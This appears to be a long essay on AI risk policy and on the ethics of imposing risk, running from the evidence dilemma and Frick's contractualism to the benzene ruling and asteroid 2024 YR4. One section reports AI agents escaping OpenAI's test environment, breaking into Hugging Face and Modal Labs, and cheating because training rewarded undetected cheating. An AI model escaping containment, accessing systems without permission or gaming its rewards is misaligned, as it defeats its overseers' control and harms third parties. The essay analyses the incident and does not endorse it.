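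Narayanan and Kapoor have a good argument against a government that defends a ban by pointing to a survey, but they haven't shown that the danger is small or that no other argument could justify a ban. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, seems to accept that the numbers are unreliable without finding this reassuring. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk, but that 10 per cent within a decade is not an unreasonable figure.

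Another objection is that demanding proof first can favour inaction by default, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025. If a company may continue until somebody proves its product dangerous, it can continue even when the proof is missing only because nobody has looked. By contrast, a company can't sell a new medicine until it has tested it, so a lack of evidence delays the medicine instead of the regulator. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, interviewed in an AFP report in Gulf News in September 2026, wants governments to license AI much as they license medicine and aviation. That would give companies a reason to produce the evidence, but it would also make people wait for products that turn out to be safe, which is Sunstein's worry about drug testing.

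The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, it may arrive too late. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this risk of waiting at the start of their 2024 essay.

Governments can make the dilemma less severe by paying for evidence or requiring companies to share it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their longer 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor urge policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a major goal in itself. In *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, published in The Korea Times, Bloomberg's editors want Congress to fund government testing of high-risk models and require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents in confidence.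 These measures cost far less than a ban, and people who think a catastrophe is likely have as much reason to want them as people who doubt it. But they don't settle what a government should do with the results, as the events of 2026 showed.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from the environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that 700 agents were involved and that they were trying to solve a problem. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that they also took data from another company, Modal Labs.

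Some people saw this as a sign of much worse to come. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told Information Age that it was a "seismic shift in cybersecurity" and called for urgent action. The Los Angeles Times connected it with the long-standing fear that agents will do more damage as people give them more responsibility. In September, others in the industry supported Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, although Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*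 notes that he considers the risk from present models low.

Sceptics give a more ordinary explanation. Two contributors to Breakthrough Journal point out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards, set the agents impossible tasks and kept them in a poorly secured environment. The agents had learned to cheat because training rewarded undetected cheating. The contributors compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and they see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in models released with reasonable safeguards. Bloomberg's editors likewise blame weak oversight and engineering flaws, and conclude that the incidents call for "prudence more than panic". Narayanan and Kapoor note that the break-in did no known harm to ordinary people.

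An engineering flaw can still be a serious warning, as the erosion of the Shuttle's seals was. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to leave their test environment, just as the seals were not supposed to erode, and the lack of injuries doesn't make the containment adequate. The test-flight comparison is also imperfect, because a test pilot accepts the risk of a crash and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

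The comparison with the Shuttle is limited, though, because engineers knew how a leaking seal could destroy the vehicle, while nobody has established how a break-in at a software company would lead to billions of deaths. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, argues that the physical steps in such scenarios are much harder than people assume. In Thorstad's terms, the incident is good evidence that capable agents can be misaligned, and it weakens his argument that modern models understand too much to go badly wrong. But the agents were apparently trying to solve the problem they had been given, which is different from seeking permanent control over humanity.

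How much the break-in should change anyone's mind depends on how surprising it was. Suppose someone thought there was a 1 per cent chance that AI would eventually cause a catastrophe. She also thought a break-in like this was 90 per cent likely to have happened by now if AI was that dangerous, and 60 per cent likely if it was not. After the break-in, her estimate should rise only to about 1.5 per cent. If she had thought the break-in was just 5 per cent likely if AI was safe, her estimate should rise to about 15 per cent. These numbers are invented, and few people on either side wrote down their own beforehand, so it is easy for everyone to say that the incident fits what they already believed.

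Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Scripps News that scientific claims, including claims about extinction by AI, have to be falsifiable. People who want to wait for evidence can fairly ask the pessimists what would prove them wrong, but they should also be prepared to say what would persuade them to act. The Breakthrough contributors come close to doing so. If they are reassured because every prominent incident has involved a model under test, a similar break-in by a released model with its normal safeguards on would remove that reassurance.

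## The case for putting people harmed now first

Someone can accept every estimate of a future danger and still think that people who are already suffering should come first. Suppose a town council can afford either to raise a flood wall or to repair forty damp flats where children have developed asthma. An engineer puts the chance of a serious flood at 1 in 100 a year. One councillor might vote for the flats because he thinks the engineer is exaggerating, and better flood records could change his mind. Another might believe the engineer but still vote for the flats, because the children are ill now and nobody has drowned. Flood records are unlikely to change her mind, because she thinks a person who is suffering now has a moral claim to help that a possible future victim lacks.

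She could have several reasons for this. The children are certainly ill, whereas the flood may never come. Their illness is urgent, since each winter in the damp makes it worse. They are identified, because the council knows their names and addresses. And if the council ignored their parents' complaints for years, it has wronged them and owes them the repairs as a matter of justice. All these reasons apply to the children, but in other cases only some of them do.

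| Who needs help | Certain harm? | Urgent? | Identified? | Wronged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children in flats that the council neglected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pensioner whose employer underpaid her years ago | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A patient with a 10 per cent chance of dying tonight | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whoever will die on a large country's roads next month | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly not |

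Some people will certainly die on the roads next month, so if certainty is what matters, they have as good a claim as the children. Urgency can also favour prevention, as it does if the wall has to be finished before the autumn storms and the flats could wait until spring. Identity and justice separate present victims from possible ones more clearly, but philosophers disagree about whether identity should count at all and whether people at risk have already been harmed.

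### Is being put at risk already a harm?

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian on the pavement who never notices her. Most people would probably say that Beth wronged him. But he was neither injured nor frightened, so if she also harmed him, the harm must lie in the risk itself.

Philosophers call a risk pure when the danger comes to nothing and the person exposed to it never finds out. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, describes a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. No bullet fires, and she never does it again. If the housemate learned of it the next morning, she might lose sleep, buy a lock or move out, and these would be ordinary harms. People who know they live under a threat can suffer in this way for years. The dispute is over whether the housemate is harmed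 if she never finds out.

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argued that people exposed to an unwanted risk suffer a harm even if the feared accident never happens. In her example, a man flies passengers in his plane after failing to repair its engine. Even if the plane lands safely, the passengers would have preferred not to fly with a defective engine. Finkelstein thinks people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so the man made his passengers worse off during the flight, and the safe landing doesn't undo this.

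Bowen objects that people usually want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury. A skier who hopes for snow only so that he can ski gains nothing from it if he stays at home. Similarly, a passenger who lands safely despite a faulty engine has got what she really wanted. Bowen allows that a risk might harm people who dislike being at risk for its own sake. But it would be odd if the faulty engine harmed them and not the passengers in the next row, who only wanted to arrive alive.

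Another problem is that Finkelstein measures risk by how often people in the same position come to harm. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry pointed out that everyone belongs to many groups, each with a different rate. Suppose 1 in 100 flights with this defect crashes, but only 1 in a million flights on a Thursday does. A passenger on a defective plane on a Thursday belongs to both groups, so whether she faces a risk that she would have refused depends on which group we choose. Whether she has broken her leg doesn't depend on such a choice. Adler (2003) argued in *Risk, Death and Harm* that regulators should abandon this measure of risk because it has no moral basis.

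A preference-based account also implies that harm is almost everywhere, since every drive to the shops puts somebody at a slight risk they would rather not face. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, nevertheless defends the view that an unwanted risk can be a harm, while acknowledging that the view is widely unpopular. *Harm and risks of harm*, Zhou's thesis on the same question, argues that people are harmed only if their well-being falls. By that measure, a faulty engine harms an unsuspecting passenger only if the unwanted risk itself lowers her well-being, which Bowen denies.

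Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, gives a different explanation based on autonomy, the ability to shape one's own life by choosing from a range of worthwhile options. If someone hides a trap on a footpath, walkers lose a safe route even if none of them ever takes it. Oberdiek doesn't claim that every risk has this effect. A trap in a remote forest, for example, doesn't reduce the options of someone who lives and works in a city.

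Oberdiek measures a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have. Rowe objects that such a risk may exist only in somebody's mind. He imagines that Beth points a revolver at Adam as he sits on a park bench. She reasonably believes that it holds one live round and five empty chambers, but the round is a blank. On her evidence, there is a one in six chance that she will kill him. In fact, the bench is as safe as before, so she has not taken away any of his options.

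Bowen objects that the autonomy account leaves out people who clearly matter. The sleeping housemate was not choosing anything when the trigger clicked, so it is hard to say which option she lost. A baby or a person in the late stages of Alzheimer's disease has no autonomy of this kind to lose, but playing Russian roulette with either would be just as serious.

Oberdiek's supporters could avoid Rowe's objection by counting only risks that really exist, such as the risk from a live round. Rowe answers with another case, in which Beth's machine spins twenty numbered balls and fires a gun at Adam if it draws number 13. Rowe asks when the harm would occur. It can't occur before Beth switches the machine on, because there is no risk yet. Once the machine has drawn a ball, the risk is over and Adam is either shot or safe. The only time left is while the balls are spinning. But suppose a perfect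 predictor already knows that number 13 will not come up. Someone who knew this and was looking after Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine. Rowe concludes that the spinning balls do Adam no harm.

Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that Rowe has the wrong idea of probability. He suggests treating the real risk as the best judgement anyone could make from all the facts. Like the temperature, a risk in this sense doesn't depend on anybody's beliefs, so it can make Adam unsafe without his knowing. If a perfect predictor could tell that number 13 will not come up, the best possible judgement is that Adam will live, so he was never at risk and the example proves nothing.

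This answers Rowe's argument, but it makes harm from risk very hard to detect. If perfect prediction is possible, nobody who escapes injury was ever really at risk. If it isn't, we would have to know how close to perfect a prediction could get before we could say how much Beth harmed Adam. Rowe similarly notes that people usually can't tell what real risk they are imposing.

Bowen's last argument seems the hardest to answer, because it applies to any account of why risk is harmful. Suppose someone exposes one person to a 50 per cent chance of an electric shock and another to a 25 per cent chance of the same shock. If a shock counts as 100 units of harm and a risk counts in proportion to its probability, the risks alone are harms of 50 and 25. If both people then receive the shock, their totals are 150 and 125. But they have had the same shock, and it seems wrong to say that one has suffered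 more harm than the other. Finkelstein answers that the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so both totals are 100. But then the same shock makes one person worse off by only 50 and the other by 75, which Bowen finds no more believable.

### Wrong without being harmful

If being put at risk is a harm, the residents by the river are already being harmed, and the councillor could not say that only the children have been. She would have to compare the two harms, and she might still choose the flats, because a 1 in 100 chance of a flood could be a small harm compared with asthma.

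Being put at risk probably isn't a harm in most cases, but that doesn't make the risk acceptable. Rowe thinks that Beth wrongs Adam when she pulls the trigger, even though the round is a blank and he is in no danger, but that imposing a risk is less wrong because the risk itself does no harm. Many philosophers accept that people have a right not to be put at risk as well as a right not to be harmed, according to Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024). For example, a police officer can stop a drunk driver who hasn't injured anyone.

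People who sue for negligence generally have to show an injury. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (a different Perry) argue that this is unfair, and that people exposed to unreasonable risks should be able to seek a court order or damages before anything happens to them.

There can also be a duty to prevent a danger that nobody is imposing. An asteroid doesn't wrong anyone, but a government that could deflect one cheaply would fail its citizens if it did nothing. The five premises for early action don't include the claim that someone has already been harmed, so the argument doesn't depend on who is right about Beth and Adam.

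### The trapped miner and the safety budget

Suppose a rockfall traps a miner underground, and digging him out would cost £3 million. If the company spent the same money on stronger roof supports, it could expect to prevent ten deaths among its 1,000 miners over the next decade. The trapped man is an identified victim, while the ten are statistical victims, and even afterwards nobody will know which miners the supports saved. Most people would dig, and many would think badly of a manager who stopped to work out the alternatives.

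In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen called this response the rule of rescue. It is the strong sense that we must save a particular person from death if we can, whatever else the money might achieve. Jonsen was writing about expensive treatments such as artificial hearts, and he saw that the rule could conflict with spending a health budget where it does the most good.

The rule describes how people respond, but it doesn't show that they are right. They may respond this way partly because reporters can photograph a trapped man and interview his family. The men whom the roof supports would save also have families, but nobody knows who these men are. It is hard to see why that should make their deaths matter less.

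One way to test the rule is to ask what the miners would choose before any accident. If they expect one of the 1,000 to be trapped and ten to be killed by falling rock, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing the rescue and a 1 in 100 chance of needing the supports, so each should vote for the supports. They might still want a promise of rescue, because it would be frightening to work underground for a company that would leave them there. That is a good reason to keep some money for rescues, but this reassurance is a benefit to every miner, and the company would have to compare it with the other benefits the money could buy.

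### Discounting each person's claim by its probability

The philosopher Johann Frick gives a more principled reason to favour the trapped man. It starts from contractualism, a theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, under which an act is right if we can justify it to every person it affects. Contractualists compare people's claims one at a time and don't add them up. They would save one woman's life before curing any number of headaches, because no single headache is nearly as bad as her death.

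Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* how Frick extends contractualism to risk. In Frick's view, a person who may suffer a harm has the claim they would have if it were certain, reduced in proportion to how unlikely the harm is. Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Expected deaths | Strongest claim against it |
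|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 0 | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 1,000 | A 0.1% chance of death |
| 3 | 999,000 children recover fully and 1,000 known children die | 1,000 | Certain death |

Suppose that full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. With vaccine 2, each child can expect 9.99, so a parent who cared only about her own child would choose it over vaccine 1. Frick concludes that we should choose it for all million children, because we could tell each child that it was their best chance. But we could not say this to the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 is certain not to save, so he ranks that vaccine last. Vaccines 2 and 3 leave about the same number dead, but Frick thinks it matters whether we know in advance of particular children who will die.

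This gives the councillor a good argument. A child who is certainly ill has a strong claim, and each of a thousand residents with a small chance of drowning has a weak one. If claims can't be added together, the residents' claims can never outweigh the child's.

The method also means that the company should change its mind when the roof falls. Before the accident, each miner has a stronger claim to the supports than to a rescue fund, so the company should buy the supports. Once the rock has trapped a particular man, his claim is to avoid certain death, and the company should spend the money on him instead. The same spending would still save the same number of lives. Supporters may say this is right because the trapped man's situation has changed. Critics think it shows the method gives too much importance to when we happen to ask the question.

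### Objections from those who look at who ends up dead

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, tests Frick's approach with a lottery that will select 800 of 8 million New Yorkers to be killed. We can save either those 800 or Ted, who will otherwise certainly die. Until the draw, each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. If we discount their claims by that probability and compare them with Ted's one by one, his is far stronger, so we should save him and let 800 people die. In a more extreme version, the same reasoning tells us to save Ted's left hand rather than the lives of a trillion people selected from a population of a quintillion.

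In Rüger's smaller-scale counterexample, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the rest of extra-heavy glass. We must choose whether he fires once at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or once at each of the others, where the glass will stop the bullets but splinters will disfigure the hostages. On a scale where full health is 10, disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we should spare her, because no disfigured hostage would lose nearly as much. If the boxes are opaque, any hostage might be in the ordinary one. Each hostage then has a 1 in 26 chance of dying if the villain fires at the ordinary box, which gives an expected score of about 9.62. If he fires at the others, each hostage's expected score is about 9.52. On Frick's method, we should then let him kill whoever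 is in the ordinary box. Rüger finds no reason why not knowing who is in that box should make this right.

Both critics think we should pay more attention to who will actually suffer. Their objections seem sound, because in each case we know that someone will die but not who. But judging entirely by who ends up harmed also causes problems. Francis describes a vaccine that would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, at a one-in-a-million risk of death to each. The vaccine is a good bet for every child, but some will almost certainly die, and a contractualist who treats those deaths as if already known would have to withhold it. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they live with.

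Frick knows about the problem of statistical lives, and replies that comparing individual claims is only one part of morality. We also have reasons to make people better off, whoever they turn out to be, and these can favour saving the 800. Francis objects that Frick still needs a rule for when large numbers of people outweigh one person, since Frick doesn't want headaches to outweigh a death. If he finds such a rule, it may decide these cases by itself, making the discounted claims unnecessary. The objection doesn't refute Frick's reply, but it means the councillor can't rely on discounted claims alone to put the children first.

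### Counting the same uncertainty twice

In Francis's main example, a hundred Texans face certain death, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that 8 million New Yorkers will be killed. We can save the Texans or remove the danger to the New Yorkers, but not both. We know everyone in both groups by name, so the difference between them is how likely they are to die. Judged by expected deaths, protecting the New Yorkers is better, because it prevents 800 (8 million divided by 10,000) rather than 100.

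An official might accept this calculation but say that the deaths in New York are speculative and should count for only a tenth as much as the certain deaths in Texas. That would reduce the 800 to 80, and she would save the Texans. She would be making a mistake, because the deaths are speculative only in that they may not happen, and dividing by 10,000 already accounts for that.

If she doubts the estimate itself, she should change it. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the evidence for the danger is worthless and the real risk is zero. The overall probability is then 1 in 20,000 and the expected toll is 400, still more than the 100 Texans. If she thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the evidence is worthless, the expected toll falls to 40, and she should save the Texans. Doubt about the evidence can therefore reverse the decision, but she should give a reason for it and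 count it only once. She should also allow for uncertainty about the Texans' rescue. If it has only a 30 per cent chance of success, the expected number saved is 30, not 100.

Future victims of a disaster will be as real as present ones if it happens, though people sometimes call them "hypothetical". A 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster in New York will most likely kill nobody, but if the disaster happens, 8 million people will die, and each will lose as much as each of the Texans would have. The same is true of people who are not yet born. A girl born in 2035 who dies in a flood in 2040 will lose as much as a girl who drowns today. This is true whether or not it is a loss for a possible person never to exist, because the girl in the example does exist when the flood comes.

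Francis thinks Frick's reasoning is subtler than the official's. Frick's method discounts a New Yorker's claim for improbability, to a ten-thousandth of a claim against certain death. Many contractualists would then ignore the claim completely because it is so small, as they ignore a headache when a life is at stake. Francis argues that a claim against a risk of death is still about death, so it should be able to compete with a claim against certain death, however small the risk. He would therefore protect the New Yorkers. But he also rejects the view that enough headaches can outweigh a life, so someone can agree with him here without thinking that only totals matter. How small a probability must be before we may ignore it is a separate dispute.

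### What we owe to people already wronged

The best reply on behalf of present victims is that whoever harmed them owes them a remedy. This doesn't rely on the harm being certain or on our being able to name the victims. A man who owes his neighbour £500 can't refuse to pay because a charity would do more good with the money. The neighbour's claim comes from the loan, so a better use for the money doesn't weaken it. Similarly, if a factory has poisoned a village's well, its owners owe the villagers clean water and medical care, even if spending the same money on new valves at another site would prevent more poisonings.

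If the council ignored its tenants' complaints for years, the councillor can likewise argue that the council made the children ill and ought to put that right, even if the wall would prevent more illness and death. This argument doesn't imply that the residents by the river matter less or that a flood is unlikely. It also explains a case that discounted claims do not, that of people injured by risky but useful activities such as driving. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* addresses this case, according to its abstract.

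Frick judges a risk by what each person could expect beforehand. By that standard, a safe driver who injures a cyclist has not wronged him. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* concludes that Frick's method therefore can't explain why we owe the cyclist compensation. If we do owe it, the reason must involve what actually happened to him.

However, duties of this kind don't justify always putting people harmed now first. They bind only whoever did the wrong, and perhaps a government that allowed it. A child whose asthma is nobody's fault may need help just as badly as one who was wronged, but she can't claim it as a debt. The duties also end once the debt is paid in full, and they can give way in an emergency. Most of us would forgive the man for repaying his neighbour a week late if he had spent the £500 on getting an injured stranger to hospital.

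People at risk can also have claims of justice. If Beth injured a cyclist last month, she owes him compensation, but she must also stop driving drunk immediately, even if she hasn't finished paying him. Her duty to Adam doesn't depend on totals either. Likewise, a factory that has poisoned one well and is about to poison another must compensate the first village and repair its valves. Saying that it could afford only one would be a poor excuse.

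The conflict is sharper for a government that caused neither problem and can't pay to solve both. It owes neither group a debt, so it has to compare how badly each needs help, how likely the harm is and how much the money would achieve. Whether money spent on one group would otherwise have gone to the other is a separate question.

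## How likely a catastrophe must be before it counts

A council choosing between repairing damp flats and building a flood wall can look up how often the river floods. It won't spend anything to protect the town hall from a meteorite, and hardly anyone thinks it should. Somewhere between these two cases, a danger becomes too likely to ignore. People disagree about where, and about whether a danger should count at all if all anyone can say is that it might happen.

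### Arguments from mere possibility

Opponents of nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, used to warn that it could produce implants for controlling people's minds, or machines that copied themselves until they replaced humanity. Enthusiasts promised cheap solar energy and tiny devices that would clear blocked arteries. Nobody knew whether any of this was feasible. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls both sides' reasoning "mere possibility arguments". Such an argument concludes that we should avoid an action because it can lead to a bad outcome, or pursue it because it can lead to a good one.

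Hansson thinks such arguments are sometimes sound. In his example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe it is, but he should still put it down. But people can invent any number of these arguments, because almost any action might conceivably end in disaster. Hansson therefore proposes two tests to tell which ones matter to a particular decision.

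The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite outcome of the same action. Suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because the devices might turn out to be toxic after years of use. But the devices might also cure diseases better than any current treatment. If the cure is at least as plausible as the poisoning, and at least as important, the mere possibility of poisoning is no reason to stop.

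An equally possible opposite effect therefore cancels the argument, but Hansson adds two qualifications. First, if the good and bad outcomes are equally important, the argument against the research fails, but that is not an argument in favour of it. Second, the two possibilities cancel only while nobody has evidence that one is more likely than the other. If the devices poisoned laboratory rats, for example, their opponents would have evidence of harm, and the mere possibility of a cure would no longer be enough to answer them.

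The test of alternative causes is to ask whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the action. Critics said that nanotechnology could create a "nano divide" between people who have it and people who don't. Hansson thinks this argument fails because the world already has such divides in sanitation, medicine and computing, and any other technology that received the money instead would probably create another. The same test also weakens some enthusiasts' claims. Nanotechnology might make it cheap to remove salt from seawater, but biotechnology might too, which makes this hope a reason to support research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular.

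The warning about the pistol passes both tests. Nobody can name a benefit of pulling the trigger that is as plausible as a forgotten cartridge and as important as the man's life, and putting the pistol down would keep it from shooting him. But this example is easier than most, because he gives up nothing by putting the pistol down and everyone knows how a loaded pistol kills, even though there is no evidence about this particular gun.

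Harder cases depend on judgement. Insect-sized flying robots might be used to attack people, or they might gather intelligence that makes war less likely. Hansson doesn't say which is more plausible. His tests at least make people look for opposing possibilities, when they might otherwise consider only those that someone has mentioned or that suit their opinion.

### The many-gods objection

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God. If God exists, belief brings eternal happiness, and if not, the believer has lost very little. Critics replied that a different god might reward people who follow the evidence and punish anyone who believes just to be safe. If Pascal's God deserves attention merely because he is possible, so does this one, and Pascal's advice would be dangerous.

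Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe Manson's argument against a rule he called the catastrophe principle. The rule requires precautions against any activity that might cause a catastrophe, even if this is merely possible. But the precaution might always cause a catastrophe too, so the rule also forbids the precaution.

The natural solution is to require some evidence of danger before the precautionary principle applies, as Sandin and colleagues do, but then somebody has to decide how much. Turner and Hartzell call this the threshold problem. If hardly any evidence is required, almost everything counts as a threat, but if a great deal is required, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. Turner and Hartzell conclude that no version of the principle can be made precise without becoming implausible.

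That seems a little too pessimistic. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is no less arbitrary, yet towns use it. Judges and astronomers have also had to choose thresholds, or at least say roughly where they would fall.

### The benzene case

Benzene is a chemical found in petrol and used to make plastics, solvents and detergents. By the late 1970s there was strong evidence that heavy exposure caused leukaemia. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had very little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million, but its policy was to assume that no amount of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless proven otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could meet. The new limit would reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers. OSHA expected it to cost $266 million in equipment, about $200 million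 in the first year and $34 million in each later year.

The Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, held that OSHA had to find a "significant" risk at the existing limit before lowering it. In his view, Congress had not meant the agency to impose hundreds of millions of dollars in costs because of the mere possibility that some worker would get cancer.

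Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour will be fatal. Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but Stevens added that this requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA didn't have to calculate an exact probability or wait for workers to die, and it could err on the side of protecting them too much if reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

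The two numbers look a million times apart, but the first is the risk from one drink and the second is the risk from a habit. Someone who has eight drinks of this water a day for fifty years takes the one-in-a-billion chance 146,000 times, for a total risk of about 1 in 7,000. The risk from benzene adds up too. An industry witness had estimated that exposure at current levels would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That is 1 in 90,000 for each worker each year, but about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. A probability can seem negligible just because it is stated for a single exposure or a short period.

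OSHA later estimated that the risk was well above one in a thousand over a working life. In 1987 it adopted the limit of 1 part per million after all. Since then it has used one in a thousand as a rough guide to which risks are significant, although Stevens had offered that figure only as an example.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers agreed on thresholds for acting on a possible asteroid impact before they needed them. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories around the world, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* lists both groups' 2017 thresholds.

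| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Start planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |
| Start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |

SMPAG describes the 1 per cent threshold as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late, and as a figure that people and governments can understand. The threshold for preparing on the ground is higher because officials first need to know which places are in the asteroid's path. Planning for space missions starts sooner because they need more time.

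On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had passed the Earth two days earlier. It was due to come close again on 22 December 2032. The first estimate of the chance of an impact on that date was about 0.05 per cent (Borzych, 2025, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*). That was high enough for observers to keep tracking the asteroid but far too low for a warning.

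| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | Observatories track the asteroid as a matter of routine |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | IAWN notifies the United Nations |
| 5 February | 1.6% | Space agencies discuss missions but recommend none |
| 18 February | 3.1% (the peak) | Observers turn to the world's largest telescopes |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN announces that there is no significant threat |

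The warning, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), gave the asteroid's likely size as 40 to 90 metres and said an impact could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. It said the probability of impact might rise to a few tens of per cent, but would more likely fall back below 1 per cent. According to SMPAG's web page, *Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*, the space agencies thought on 31 January that it was too early for immediate action, and five days later that it was too early to recommend specific missions.

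Observers had limited time because the asteroid was moving away and growing fainter. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, describe searching old images and finding an earlier sighting from 25 December. By the end of January, only telescopes about two metres across or larger could help. Moonlight then stopped all observations for about a week. When the asteroid came back into view, observers used some of the world's largest telescopes, including the Very Large Telescope in Chile and the Keck telescope in Hawaii, to measure the positions that ruled out an impact.

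The estimate rose before it fell because better measurements narrowed the area where the asteroid could be, and for a while the Earth was still inside it. At first, astronomers might know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. It would hit the Earth only if it crossed within a particular stretch of about 16,400 kilometres, so the chance is 1.6 per cent. If new observations halve the line and that stretch is still on it, the chance doubles to 3.3 per cent. If later observations rule out that stretch, the chance drops to zero, even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed.

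A warning threshold of 1 per cent produces many false alarms. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, estimated that an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 hits the Earth about once every 5,000 years. If the probabilities are accurate, there should be about a hundred warnings for each impact, or one every fifty years. These false alarms are tolerable because a warning leads mostly to more observation.

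Some invented costs show why the response could come in stages. Suppose that an impact would do £50 billion of damage on average, a mission to prevent it would cost £1 billion, and extra telescope time would cost £5 million. At the first estimate of 0.05 per cent, the expected loss was £25 million, enough to justify the telescope time but not the mission. At the peak of 3.1 per cent, the expected loss was £1.55 billion, more than the price of the mission. Even then, ordering the mission would have been a mistake, because a few more nights of observation would probably show that it was unnecessary.

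The delay would have done little harm. Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025), in *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, found that pushing the asteroid off course looked impractical, but that missions to smash it to pieces could launch as late as 2031 or 2032. The observations were more urgent, because after the spring of 2025 the asteroid would be too faint to see from the ground until 2028.

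When astronomers ruled out an impact with the Earth, they were already concerned that the asteroid might hit the Moon in 2032, and the chance of that reached 4.3 per cent. Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, calculated that debris from such an impact could, in the worst cases, expose satellites to as many small meteoroids as they would normally meet in years, or even a decade. Barbee and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that the best missions to inspect the asteroid would launch in late 2028, which left about three years to build a spacecraft. Engineers would have had to do most of that work before the asteroid was visible from the ground again.

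Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, when the asteroid was far too faint for any telescope on the ground, made this unnecessary. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, calculated that it will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre and ruled out an impact with the Earth for the next hundred years. As of 5 March 2026, IAWN's *2024 YR4* puts the chance of a lunar impact at zero.

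### Pascal's mugging

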